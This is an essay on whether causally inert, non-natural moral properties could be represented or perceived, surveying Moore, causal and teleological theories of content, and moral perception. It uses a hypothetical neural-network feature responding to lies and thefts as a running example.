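# Non-natural value, causal inertness and informational theories of evaluative content

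## Non-natural value and the problem of how it could be represented

In moral philosophy, non-naturalism is the view that evaluative properties, such as being good, bad, wrong or unjust, exist and are neither identical with nor reducible to any property of the kind the sciences study. Most of its recent defenders add that these properties are causally inert, meaning that they never themselves cause anything. In the philosophy of mind, many theories explain how a state comes to be about something by what causes the state or what it carries information about. Anyone who accepts both views will find it hard to explain how a person, or anything else, could have a thought about wrongness.

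Suppose researchers find a feature in a neural network, meaning a unit or direction in the network's internal activity that responds to a recognisable kind of input. This feature is active on descriptions of lies and thefts and inactive on descriptions of gifts and greetings. It might represent wrongness, or it might represent only lying and stealing, which happen to be wrong. The activity fits both interpretations, because every lie and theft in the sample is wrong and none of the gifts or greetings is.

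A state's content is what it represents, and this determines whether the state is accurate or mistaken. Outside the sample, the feature can be accurate on one candidate content and mistaken on the other. Suppose the network reads about a poker player who falsely tells the table that she has nothing in her hand, and the feature becomes active. If the feature represents lying or stealing, its activity is accurate, because the player said something false in order to deceive. If it represents wrongness, its activity is a mistake, at least for anyone who thinks that bluffing at poker wrongs nobody. The feature also stays inactive when the network reads a description of a beating, which is accurate if it represents lying or stealing but a mistake if it represents wrongness.

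Philosophers call such mistakes misrepresentation, and a theory of content has to leave room for them. If the feature represented whatever activated it, it could never be in error. The theory also has to explain content without presupposing it. A researcher could label the feature "wrongness", but the label gets its meaning from English speakers who already think about wrongness, and the theory has to explain their thoughts too. In *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, the philosopher McPherson makes the related point that not every concept can get its meaning from an analysis into further concepts, because this would lead to circularity or regress. At some point, the theory has to explain what connects a thought to the world without using "means", "is about" or "represents". McPherson calls this the problem of semantic access. The problem is to explain what enables the concept of a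 cat to let us think about certain animals, and the concept of what we ought to do to let us think about obligations.

### Moore on the simple and the non-natural

The best-known statement of non-naturalism is G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore held that good, like yellow, is a simple notion. One can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but he thought that good and yellow have no parts to list, and that nobody who lacks either notion can get it from a description. He took the property of being good to be indefinable, but he thought philosophers could still find out which things have it, and that this was a main business of ethics.

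Moore's main support for this is the open question argument. It applies to any proposed definition, such as that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. A person who grants that we desire to desire a thing can still ask whether it is good, and she is not then asking whether we desire to desire it. Similarly, someone can doubt whether pleasure is good, as some philosophers have, but nobody who understands the words can doubt whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore concluded that "good" stands for something distinct from any natural property offered as its definition.

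The argument has been heavily criticised. It seems to assume what it has to prove, because a naturalist who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* describes a more careful version, which starts from the premise that the question seems open to competent speakers and proposes that the best explanation is that it really is open. A deeper objection grants that the question is open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains, the concepts of water and H2O differ, and it took experiments to discover that water is H2O, yet they pick out the same property. Goodness might likewise be a natural property that we think about under a distinctive concept. Some non-naturalists reply that water is a special case. To be water is to be whatever explains the behaviour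 of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves chemistry to identify what that is, and they think goodness leaves nothing to be identified in this way. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

Whether or not the argument proves non-naturalism, relying on it meant that Moore gave up a definition that would have solved the problem of semantic access. If "right" meant "pleasure-maximising", a good account of how we think about pleasure would largely explain how we think about rightness. McPherson observes that Moore had little to say about what else might explain it. Moore took it for granted that people think about goodness. He wrote that anyone who asks whether a thing has intrinsic value has the unique property before his mind. In the preface to *Principia Ethica*, he describes his basic ethical propositions as incapable of proof and adds, "I imply nothing whatever as to the manner or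 origin of our cognition".

### Where causal inertness comes in

In "Naturalistic Ethics", the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore defines nature as the subject-matter of the natural sciences and psychology, which includes everything that has existed, exists or will exist in time. He distinguishes natural properties from others by asking whether we can imagine a property existing by itself in time. He thought that most properties of objects pass this test, because they are more like parts of the object than predicates attached to it, but that goodness fails it. He does not define the non-natural as that which has no effects, though readers who come to him through recent debates may expect him to.

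In the fourth chapter, *Metaphysical Ethics*, Moore says that good is a predicate that "neither does nor can exist". He says we cannot separate a thing's goodness from it and transfer it to something else, even with the most delicate scientific instruments. Good things exist in time and we can perceive them, but Moore compares goodness itself to the number two, which he thinks has a kind of being without existing.

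All of this concerns time, existence and perception, but Moore also discusses causes. Some things, he says, are good as means because they bring about things that are good in themselves. He also allows that willing and feeling may be among the causes of our ever coming to think anything good, but warns that showing what caused a thing does not show what the thing is. He aimed this warning at philosophers who identify the good with what we will, but it is also hard to reconcile with any simple causal theory of content, on which a state represents what causes it in the right way.

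Moore does not conclude in these passages that a timeless property has no effects, though it is hard to see what such a property could contribute to events that happen at particular times. C. D. Broad objected that the roundness and brownness of a penny cannot exist in time by themselves either, so Moore's test would make them non-natural too. Moore abandoned the test in 1942, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

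Philosophers mostly began defining non-naturalism by causal inertness later. The same entry lists eight ways of distinguishing natural properties and credits the one based on causal powers to a 1983 paper by David Lewis. *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought* (Werner 2020) defines non-naturalism in its opening sentence as the view that normative properties do not depend on our responses, are irreducible to natural properties and are causally inert. ("Normative" covers what we ought to do and have reason to do, as well as what is good.) Werner says that non-naturalists generally accept causal inertness and names Graham Oddie as an exception.

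Irreducibility and causal inertness are best treated separately. Zangwill points out in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties* that if "natural" means "causal", moral properties may turn out to be natural, because it is plausible that they have effects. A philosopher who thought that injustice causes revolutions would then count as a naturalist, even if she also thought that no scientist could ever say what injustice is. So "non-natural" should mean only that a property is not identical with or reducible to anything scientists study. A non-naturalist may then accept or reject the further claim that such properties are inert.

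### Supervenience and grounds

A causally inert property can still be systematically related to ordinary facts. Value supervenes on such facts: two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some ordinary respect. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, gave an early statement of this principle for intrinsic value, which he defined as value that depends only on a thing's own nature. He held that if a thing has such value to a certain degree, anything exactly like it must have it to the same degree.

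When Moore says that exactly similar things must have the same value, he means more than that no two such things have ever differed in value, which could be true by accident if every valuable thing were unique. The necessity is not causal either, because a thing exactly like a beautiful one would be equally beautiful in a universe with quite different causal laws, much as a patch exactly like a yellow one would still be yellow there. Moore also could not see how logic alone would establish the claim, and he admitted that he did not know precisely what "must" meant here.

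Moore mentions causal laws here only to describe how a thing's value depends on its nature. That dependence would survive any change in the laws of nature, so it is not causal. He does not raise the separate question of whether a thing's goodness affects anything. He sharpens the later puzzle by adding that value, although it depends entirely on a thing's intrinsic properties, is not one of them. A list of all those properties would describe the thing completely without mentioning its value.

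Supervenience is a pattern in which properties go together. It does not identify the facts that make a thing good or bad, which philosophers call "grounds". In Zangwill's example, Caligula's act was bad because he took pleasure in causing pain for its own sake, so that pleasure is the ground of the badness. Similarly, an act's being a lie can be the ground of its being wrong.

The facts that guarantee a thing's value can differ from the facts that ground it. Belonging to the set of good things guarantees that a thing is good but does not make it good. A ground may also fail to guarantee the value it grounds. On Zangwill's account, an act is wrong because it is a lie only if nothing defeats the wrongness, but the absence of defeaters is not part of what makes the act wrong. The rules of poker are plausibly a defeater, which is why a player who bluffs lies without doing wrong. Zangwill acknowledges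 that the relation between grounds and supervenience is controversial, and a philosopher who counts the absence of defeaters as part of the ground would describe the bluff differently.

The ordinary facts about an act fix whether it is wrong, so a feature in the network that tracked those facts closely enough would also track wrongness, even if wrongness had no effect on it. In each example, the words describing the lie or the theft change the network's activity. The wrongness of the act, if it is causally inert, adds nothing to that change.

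### Three claims that cannot all hold

The problem takes the form of three claims, each of which many philosophers have found plausible:

- Value is causally inert.
- A state represents a property only if a suitable link of cause or information connects the state with that property.
- Some states represent value.

The idea that value is causally inert is appealing when we try to give a full causal explanation of, say, a theft that distresses its victim. That explanation includes the loss, the victim's beliefs and the victim's nervous system, and it is not obvious that the wrongness of the theft adds anything. The reason to require a link between a representation and what it represents is to distinguish representation from coincidence. A crack in a wall may have the outline of a neighbour's cat, but it is not a picture of that cat if the cat had nothing to do with it. The claim that some states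 represent value is supported by the fact that people argue about whether a theft was wrong, and it seems perverse to tell them that they are not thinking about wrongness.

The three claims contradict each other outright if the link has to be causal and run from the property to the state. On informational theories, a state represents something whose presence it makes certain or more probable, and supervenience allows a state to do this even for a property that has no effects. Whether the claims conflict then depends on what counts as a "suitable" link. Informational theories usually add further conditions, because the feature's activity also makes it more probable that the text mentions a human being, and nobody would take that to be its content. The three claims conflict again if these conditions require a causal connection, or require the state to single out value from the grounds that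 accompany it.

Each of the main positions gives up one of the claims or rewrites it:

- Naturalists who identify value with a property that has effects deny that value is inert, and so do the few non-naturalists who give value causal powers.
- Philosophers who think that we perceive value through its grounds relax the demand for a link, so that a connection with the grounds is enough.
- Defenders of special theories of reference for non-naturalists drop the demand that the link be causal or informational.
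- Philosophers who keep both the inertness of value and the demand for a link conclude that no state represents value.
- Those who hold that feelings represent harm or biological fitness put a natural content where non-natural value was supposed to be.
- Those who hold that evaluative states direct action or respond to things, and do not describe them, also deny that such states represent value.

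David Enoch, a non-naturalist, described the difficulty in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), in a passage that Werner quotes. On the non-naturalist's view, the word "good" refers, at least sometimes, to goodness, a property that is causally inert and does not depend on our responses. Enoch asks, "How is it, then, that our word manages to latch onto that property", when it might have latched onto another property or none?

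Werner compares the case with his beliefs about his cat, Zooey. He often sees Zooey, a causal chain runs from the cat to the beliefs, and the people around him use the name for the same animal. Any of these relations might help explain why the beliefs concern Zooey and not some other cat. It is unclear whether any of them holds, or could hold, between our beliefs and a non-natural property. Both of Enoch's alternatives are also possible for the feature in the network. Instead of wrongness, it might represent an "other property" made up of lying and stealing, or it might represent nothing and merely be active on certain texts.

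### Justification, words and states

Enoch's puzzle is easily confused with the more familiar puzzle of how moral beliefs could be justified if moral facts have no influence on them. Lenman (2014) raises the familiar puzzle against Enoch in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*. On Enoch's account, evolution shaped the dispositions behind our evaluative beliefs, evolution has something like survival as its "aim", and survival, or something close to it, happens to be good. Since value is causally inert, the goodness of survival cannot explain why evolution has this aim. The match between our beliefs and the truth is therefore a happy coincidence. Lenman calls it a miracle and finds the account incredible.

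That objection assumes that the beliefs are about what is good. If they were about something else, there would be no match to explain. Enoch's question about the word "good" is therefore prior to that objection. Werner explains that critics who press the question of justification conclude that our moral beliefs are unjustified, while critics who press the question of reference conclude that nobody has beliefs about non-natural properties at all.

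Answering one question may not answer the other. If survival and goodness coincide, then people whose beliefs track survival will mostly be right about what is good, and perhaps that is enough for justification. But the coincidence would not turn a belief about survival into a belief about goodness, as Werner points out in a footnote about what our concepts evolved to track. Conversely, a person might think about goodness and still be wrong about nearly everything she calls good. Werner thinks that, on the right theory of reference, a complete account of moral knowledge would answer both questions together, but this follows from his own theory and is no reason to treat them as one question at the outset.

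Enoch's question also concerns a word, and the content of words may need a different explanation from the content of mental states. Werner notes that philosophers have framed the challenge both ways without clearly marking the difference. He focuses on concepts, understood as psychological representations, and expects that his account could extend to language. The choice matters because a speaker can use "good" for goodness partly because others in her community do, while a mental state may lack such support. Appealing to the community still leaves the question of what connects its members' thoughts with goodness. No one utters the feature in the network, and no convention assigns it a meaning, so any content it has must come from its causes, the information it carries, its place in the network's processing or the history of its training. The contrast with words is slightly less clear if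 the network learned from sentences by people who took themselves to be writing about right and wrong.

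## The view that a property with no effects cannot be represented

On a causal theory of content, the answer to Enoch's question is that nothing could make our word "good" refer to a causally inert property. In the simplest such theory, as Werner states it, a concept refers to a property if and only if the property tends to cause the concept's use. The concept of a cat, on this theory, refers to cats because cats tend to make people use it.

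The argument against non-naturalism needs only half of the theory, the claim that a concept refers to a property *only if* the property tends to cause the concept's use. If goodness is inert, it never causes anyone to use the concept GOOD, so GOOD does not refer to goodness. Werner thinks it makes no difference which causal relation is meant, and he calls every causal theory a non-starter for non-naturalists. Naturalists such as Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon have used this to support their own view, since a causal theory guarantees that moral terms refer to properties with effects.

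According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, much of the current interest in such theories goes back to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Stampe considered a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph resembles both equally, so resemblance cannot make it a photograph of Judy. It is of Judy, it seems, because she played the right causal part in producing it. If thoughts work the same way, a thought could no more be about causally inert goodness than a photograph could be of someone who had never been in front of a camera.

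### Causes that do not fix content

The simple theory fails even for the concept DOG. Dogs cause people to use it, but so do foxes in poor light. If DOG refers to whatever tends to cause its use, it refers to anything that is a dog or a fox, and a person who sees a fox and thinks "dog" has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory always allows us to replace "dog" with a disjunction such as "dog or fox". A dose of LSD might also trigger DOG, as might the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" or the image that a dog casts on the retina.

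The same problem arises for moral concepts. Suppose a man thinks it wrong to work on Sundays, and seeing his neighbour mow the lawn on a Sunday makes him think "wrong". On the simple theory, what his concept WRONG refers to includes working on Sundays, so he cannot be mistaken in thinking it wrong. His neighbour's concept has different causes and so a different reference, which means the two are not disagreeing. A causal theorist therefore has to separate the causes that fix a concept's content from those that do not.

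One proposal counts only the causes that operate in normal or ideal conditions, such as good light and a suitable distance. But a dog's retinal image causes DOG in good light too. It is also hard to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing the concept's content. Cohen points out in *Information and Content* that a microscope is essential for recognising a paramecium but useless for recognising an aardvark. Fred Dretske proposed that content depends on what triggers the concept while a person is learning it. Fodor objected that a fox shown to the learner just before the training ended would also have triggered the concept, so the learner may have acquired the concept of a dog-or-fox. We could reply that the teacher meant to teach the concept of a dog, but this explains the content of the learner's concept by the content of the teacher's thoughts.

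Robert Rupert's proposal covers only natural kinds, such as biological species, and compares how efficiently each kind triggers a term in a person's thinking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term occurs in four of six encounters with one kind, all three encounters with a second, and one of four with a third. On his proposal, the term refers to the second kind, even though the first triggered it more often in total.

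All these proposals start with the causes of a concept's use and rule some of them out. Inert goodness is never among those causes, so ruling out others cannot make it the property that the concept represents. The argument against non-naturalism therefore does not depend on a solution to the disjunction problem.

### Fodor's move from causes to laws

Fodor's own solution, the theory of asymmetric dependence, relies on laws that connect properties with symbols in the mind. In the version from 1990, which Cohen sets out, a symbol has a property as its content if it meets three conditions:

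1. It is a law that things with the property cause the symbol to occur.
2. Things with the property actually cause some of the symbol's occurrences.
3. If things with any other property cause the symbol because they have that property, their doing so depends asymmetrically on the law in condition 1.

These laws hold only when other things are equal, so it does not matter that a dog in a dark room fails to trigger DOG. Condition 2 requires actual causal contact, not just a law about what would happen. Condition 3 is meant to solve the disjunction problem. One law depends asymmetrically on another if the first would fail without the second, but the second would hold without the first. Foxes trigger DOG only because people mistake them for dogs, so DOG refers to dogs and not to foxes. If dogs stopped triggering DOG, foxes would stop too, but if people learned to recognise foxes at night, dogs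 would still trigger it.

Fodor adds that the dependence concerns what would trigger the concept at a given time, not how the person acquired it. A child may learn AARDVARK entirely from pictures, so that without them no aardvark would ever have triggered the concept. Once she has it, according to Fodor, the pictures trigger it only because aardvarks would.

A law can hold for a property that nothing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that there could be a law connecting unicorns with the concept UNICORN although there are no unicorns. (This requires dropping condition 2, which does not appear in the encyclopedia's own formulation.) If there were unicorns, they would reflect light and affect anyone who looked at them. But according to the non-naturalist, there are already plenty of good things, and their goodness affects nobody. Appealing to laws instead of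 actual causes therefore does not help the non-naturalist, because goodness would have no effects however many instances it had.

A non-naturalist could try a looser notion of law. Thefts cause people to think "wrong", and thefts are wrong, so wrong acts cause such thoughts, even if their wrongness contributes nothing. Because wrongness supervenes on ordinary facts, this generalisation might hold in merely possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor probably meant something stricter, since condition 3 concerns things that cause a symbol because they have a certain property. But if we count the generalisation as a law, the law that lies trigger WRONG would have to depend asymmetrically on the law that wrong acts trigger it.

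Half of this is plausible. If a woman decided that lying was harmless, she would stop applying WRONG to lies, but other wrong acts would still trigger the concept. The other half requires that lies would not trigger WRONG unless wrong acts in general did. The obvious reason to believe this is that people apply WRONG to lies only because they think lies are wrong, but that assumes that WRONG already refers to wrongness. Several critics, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, make the same complaint about DOG. They agree that foxes trigger DOG only because dogs do, but they think this dependence exists because DOG means dog, so Fodor has explained meaning by one of its results.

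Fodor might hope to explain the asymmetric dependence for dogs by the way dogs look and sound, but an inert property has no look or sound. Cohen adds that asymmetric dependence cannot separate two properties if each necessarily accompanies the other, such as being an aardvark and being an undetached part of an aardvark. If some complex of ordinary facts necessarily accompanies wrongness, the theory cannot separate those two either.

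### Neander and Millikan on functions

Teleological theories explain content by functions, where the function of a thing is usually what natural selection or learning favoured it for doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it cannot do so. Misrepresentation can then be a kind of malfunction. The theories differ over which functions matter, and philosophers usually illustrate this with a frog that darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things and thereby catches flies. The state in the frog's brain that triggers the tongue might represent a small, dark, moving thing or food.

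Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, and a system responds to something only if that thing causes a change in it. Ancestral frogs did well partly because small, dark, moving prey caused a particular visual state in them. Light reflected from these prey also caused the state, but selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the prey. So the state represents the prey rather than the light. It does not represent the prey as food, because the frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had.

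Neander's requirement excludes inert properties. No ancestor of ours had a perceptual system that wrongness could affect, so selection never favoured a system for responding to wrongness. The requirement also excludes many properties that do have effects. Nutritional value has many effects once the frog has swallowed the fly, but none on the frog's visual system. So a philosopher who thought that injustice causes revolutions would still have to show that it affects whatever system produces our perceptions of injustice.

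Neander offers her theory only for perception, so it does not rule out thoughts about inert properties. Ruth Millikan remarks that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow, and Neander can accept this. Some philosophers reject the causal requirement even for perception. Todd Ganson argues that we see how far away things are partly from cues that are statistically related to distance, although neither causes the other.

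Millikan's own theory gives a larger role to the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash represents danger. In general, a representation's content is the condition that explains its consumers' success on the past occasions that led to their survival and spread. In the frog, the consumer is the system for catching prey. That system succeeded in the past because there was food in front of the frog, so the state represents food.

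Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, who acquire a mutation that puts them in a certain brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from the predators, called snorf, that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, not the colour red. Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the consequence. She distinguishes the properties a state represents from those that cause it, and asks how else a tortoise could think of something as food, when nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

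Millikan's distinction is promising for non-naturalists because it means that wrongness would not have to cause the state that represents it. Werner agrees that a function need not involve a property with effects, and mentions our concept of addition, which helps us survive. But in Millikan's examples, the represented condition still makes a causal difference to the animal's success. Nutritional value does not cause the frog's perceptual state, but it does keep the frog alive, and the kimu survive because there are no snorf on the hill. Inert wrongness makes no such difference, so Millikan's theory can allow it as a content only if it helps to explain our ancestors' success non-causally and the grounds of wrongness do not already explain that success.

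### Sinclair on what moral judgements are for

Werner argues that Millikan's kind of theory gives moral concepts a natural content after all, given what those concepts are for. He relies on Sinclair's evolutionary account in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements* (2012), which begins with the problems animals face when they live in groups. For example, all the members of a group benefit from grooming each other for parasites, but they could spend ten minutes a day on it or two hours. Short sessions leave the group free to move away from predators, which suits members who resist parasites well but fight badly. Long sessions suit good fighters who are vulnerable to parasites. Natural selection can settle the group on one arrangement, but it takes generations, and human groups constantly face new problems of this kind.

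People can also influence each other by fighting or refusing to co-operate, but this is harmful to those involved. Sinclair thinks that moral discussion evolved as a less harmful method. A person who calls an act wrong shows that she is prepared to punish those who do it, usually without having to punish anyone, and the discussion moves the group towards an arrangement that its members can accept. On this account, which he calls speculative, the function of moral judgements is to produce patterns of co-operation that benefit everyone involved.

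Agreement alone does not fulfil this function. Sinclair imagines a group that settles its sexual morality by condemning whatever Anna condemns, and Anna condemns all sex. The group quickly reaches agreement, but its members are frustrated and its population collapses. Judgements of wrongness fulfilled their function in the past only when they steered people away from acts in mutually harmful patterns. On Millikan's theory, the judgement that an act is wrong therefore represents the act as part of a mutually disadvantageous pattern. It also has a directive content, roughly "Stop it!". Sinclair reaches the same result on theories that say a state represents what it has the function of indicating, because he thinks our ancestors' judgements must have been somewhat sensitive to which patterns were harmful.

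Werner concludes that moral concepts function to encourage behaviour that enhances fitness, and that enhancing fitness is surely a natural property. He expects any similar account of their function to have the same result. His argument as stated moves too quickly from function to content, since on Millikan's theory the content is the condition under which the function succeeds, not the function itself. The example of Anna fills the gap by showing that this condition is natural too.

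A non-naturalist might answer that moral judgements have the function of tracking wrongness itself. Sinclair replies that this hypothesis is less economical and that nobody has clearly explained how tracking moral properties would have helped anyone to reproduce. This is especially hard to explain if wrongness is inert. If avoiding wrong acts helped our ancestors, it helped because they avoided violence and theft, and the wrongness of these acts added no further benefit.

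Sinclair draws a weaker conclusion than Werner does. He presents the teleological conditions as sufficient for content but not necessary, so moral judgements could also have a distinctively moral content that arises in another way. We can think about unicorns by combining simpler concepts, such as those of a horse and a horn, and perhaps we form moral concepts similarly. Sinclair doubts this because it is unclear how combining concepts that merely describe acts as painful or deadly could produce a thought that recommends or forbids anything, or how combining directives could produce a new description. He allows that someone might still meet these challenges.

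### Grounds, another natural property, or nothing

If no state represents inert value, we still need to know what people are thinking about when they think "wrong". On causal theories, they are most likely thinking about the grounds, such as lying and stealing, because these trigger the concept. On Millikan's theory, combined with Sinclair's account, they are thinking about a different natural property, belonging to a mutually disadvantageous pattern. The two answers can differ on whether a particular judgment is accurate. Suppose a woman condemns a lie that belongs to a pattern from which everybody benefits. Her thought is accurate if it represents lying, but mistaken if it represents mutual disadvantage.

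Neither answer seems to capture what she meant. Sinclair points out that someone who fully understood both ideas could accept that murder is part of a mutually disadvantageous pattern and still deny that it is wrong. This is Moore's open question again, and a naturalist can again reply that wrongness and mutual disadvantage are one property under two concepts. "Wrong" would then refer, but to a natural property. Bergman (2021), in *Bargaining and descriptive content*, points out that this would also have a surprising consequence for ethics. If we can learn from evolutionary history when a judgement of wrongness is correct, we can also learn from it which acts are wrong.

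Bergman himself thinks that teleological theories leave moral judgements with no descriptive content. He accepts the main points of Sinclair's evolutionary account but compares moral judgements with desires. The function of a desire for a sugary snack is to get the person who has it a snack. It can succeed because there is one in the kitchen, because she has the money to buy one, or because she is willing to steal one. No specific condition has to hold each time the desire succeeds in the normal way, so there is no condition for it to describe. Bergman argues that the same is true of moral judgements because of how they help people bargain. He bases the argument on Millikan's kind of theory and assumes, without arguing it in detail, that it also applies to theories like Neander's.

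### Whether anyone has argued for the causal condition

This matters to the non-naturalist only if representation requires a causal link, and most defenders of causal theories have not claimed that it does. When critics objected that the addition function cannot cause anything, causal theorists typically replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they were offering only sufficient conditions for content. Stampe, Dretske and Fodor all formulated their theories this way. Cohen explains that Fodor wanted to show how a symbol *could* have content in a purely natural world, not how our symbols do.

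A concept can fail to meet a sufficient condition for reference and still refer. Similarly, if being born in a country is enough to make someone a citizen, people born abroad may be citizens too. The leading causal theorists defend only sufficient conditions, so Werner's "if and only if" is stronger than what they claim. He is still right that their theories do not help non-naturalists, because inert goodness does not meet those conditions. But GOOD could refer to goodness in some other way.

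It would also be hard to defend a requirement that every thought be causally connected to what it is about. We think about tomorrow and about unicorns, and neither causes our thoughts. Todd Buras adds that the thought "This thought is false" is about itself, although nothing causes itself. A defender of the requirement could answer the first two cases by applying it only to basic concepts. We can build TOMORROW and UNICORN from simpler concepts, and perhaps those have causal links to the world.

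That restriction makes the argument harder for Moore to escape. He held that good is simple, so GOOD would be a basic concept and would need its own causal link. A non-naturalist who took GOOD to be complex would have to find suitable ingredients for it, the difficulty Sinclair raised. The non-naturalist's best reply is probably that causal theorists make an exception for mathematical and logical concepts, which they suggest might get their content from their relations to other concepts. Unless they can explain why GOOD does not deserve a similar exception, they have merely assumed that it needs a causal link.

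The photograph of Judy shows that some relation has to single her out, and that in photography the relation is causal, but this does not supply the missing argument. Werner uses a similar example, a thought about one grey mug among thousands of identical ones, and infers only that there must be *some* special relation between a thinker and what she thinks about. Naturalism about the mind does not settle the question either. Philosophers who want to explain representation in natural terms have good reason to appeal to causes, but Cohen notes that such an explanation may also mention abstract things such as laws, properties and numbers.

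The remaining support for the condition comes from the success of causal theories elsewhere, which is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not agreed on a way to separate the causes that fix content from other causes without presupposing content. Its entry on teleological theories adds that no naturalistic theory yet makes it clear how we think about virtue, quarks or even carburettors. Carburettors have effects, which gives a causal theorist something to work with, but no causal theory yet explains how mechanics think about them. Since nobody doubts that mechanics do, the lack of a causal explanation is weak evidence that nobody thinks about goodness.

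## The view that value is perceived through the facts that ground it

Perception seems to require a causal link even if thought does not. We can think about tomorrow, which has never affected us, but we cannot see it. It therefore seems unlikely that we could perceive causally inert value. Yet people often describe moral judgement as a kind of seeing. In an example from Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977), someone rounds a corner and finds hoodlums pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight. Harman remarks that she can see that this is wrong without having to work it out.

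Several philosophers take this remark literally, and some of them think it could be true even if wrongness is non-natural. If they are right, perhaps we can think about wrongness for the same reason that we can think about cats, which is that we have seen some. The main obstacle is the causal objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* sets out as an argument:

1. To perceive a property, a person must stand in an appropriate causal relation to it.
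2. Nobody ever stands in such a relation to a moral property.
3. Therefore, nobody perceives moral properties.

Anyone who thinks that value is inert seems committed to premise 2. Few have tried to avoid the conclusion by rejecting premise 1. Crow (2014) reports in *The Mystery of Moral Perception* that every defender of moral perception he knows of accepts the causal requirement or something much like it. The debate has therefore focused on what counts as an "appropriate" relation.

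### McBrayer's replies to the causal objection

Justin McBrayer argued in 2010 that premise 2 is false on three of the most popular views about what moral properties are.

Moral properties might be secondary qualities, which a thing has because of how it strikes suitable perceivers in suitable conditions. Colours are the usual example. When a woman looks at a brown chair at midday, her experience is caused by properties of the chair other than its brownness. She still learns what colour the chair is, so McBrayer thinks she is in an appropriate causal relation to its brownness. Similarly, she could perceive the goodness of a father's hugging his child because the hug affects her in the right way. McGinn, in *Color and Causality*, agrees that we see colours without their causing us to see them, but he concludes that the causal theory of perception is false for colours. On either interpretation,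 the comparison is of little use to non-naturalists who hold that value does not depend on our responses. Brownness goes with the experience of brown because, on this view, being brown is a matter of looking brown to people like us, and these non-naturalists cannot say the same of wrongness.

If moral properties are natural properties, the reply is simpler. Perceiving wrongness might just be perceiving the infliction of needless pain, which would be no more puzzling than perceiving a chair. But non-naturalists cannot give this reply.

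McBrayer replies on behalf of non-naturalists that the causal requirement on perception is meant to rule out accidental matches. A man who hallucinates a cat on a mat does not see the cat that happens to be there, because his experience matches the world only by accident. McBrayer thinks that any connection that rules out such accidents is good enough, even if it is not strictly causal. Supervenience provides one, since the burning of the cat could not have been exactly as it was in every ordinary respect without being wrong. The burning affects the onlooker's eyes, and the wrongness necessarily comes with it, so it is no accident that something wrong is happening when she experiences wrongness.

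Critics of non-naturalism will object to the use of supervenience here. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, argues that non-naturalists must treat supervenience as a brute necessary connection between distinct properties. Väyrynen (2016) points out that a necessary connection requires explanation, and that a theory that lacks a good explanation is in that respect worse than its rivals. However, non-naturalists have this problem whether or not anyone perceives value, and an unexplained necessity rules out accidents just as well as an explained one.

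A more specific weakness of McBrayer's reply is that supervenience connects the wrongness with the burning but connects neither with the onlooker's response. Suppose one of the hoodlums finds the burning delightful. The same light reaches his eyes, and what he sees is just as wrong, but he has no experience of wrongness. Similarly, water necessarily contains hydrogen, yet a toddler who sees a glass of water does not perceive it as containing hydrogen. (Whether such a link could single out value on an informational theory of content is a separate question.) So the account also needs to explain what the onlooker has that the hoodlum lacks.

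### Audi on the perceptual and the perceptible

Robert Audi's theory of moral perception is largely about what the perceiver contributes. *Moral Perception Defended* (Audi, 2015) begins by distinguishing seeing a wrong act from seeing its wrongness. A dog can see a wrongful stabbing without seeing its wrongness, just as a person can look at a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty.

Audi also distinguishes perceptual properties from those that are merely perceptible. Colours, shapes and movements are perceptual, because the senses can picture or map them. For example, someone who feels a box in the dark could draw its outline. Nobody could draw injustice, but Audi thinks it is still perceptible, because we can perceive it *by* perceiving something else. He compares perception with action. A man greets a friend by raising his hand, but he does not raise his hand by doing anything else.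 Similarly, we see a tree by seeing the colours and shape of its foliage, and we see an injustice by seeing the facts that make the situation unjust.

Seeing those facts is not enough, since the dog may see them too. Suppose relief workers are handing out one box of food per family, and a small family gets a bigger box than larger families do. An onlooker who perceives the injustice has a felt sense of it, which she experiences as connected with the unequal shares. Audi calls this an integration of the moral element with ordinary perception. It normally disposes her to believe that the distribution is wrong *because* it gives more to one family, but she does not infer this from premises. The felt sense may be emotional, such as the revulsion of someone who sees a man deliberately spill hot tea on his wife's hand, or just a sense that something does not fit.

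She may also need some background knowledge. When she sees a man slashing a car's tyres, she can see that he is wronging someone only if she knows the car is not his and has some understanding of why destroying other people's property matters.

Audi uses the example of recognising his friend Rosaria in an airport to explain how we could perceive wrongness even if it causes nothing. Her colour and shape are the main causes of his recognising her. The property of being Rosaria does not cause the recognition, yet he sees Rosaria. Likewise, the grounds of a moral property are the main causes of our perceiving it. Audi thinks that moral properties are non-natural, but his theory is neutral about whether they have effects. He adds that some natural properties may be inert too. Being spherical affects how a thing moves, but the more general property of having a shape does not seem to cause anything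 further.

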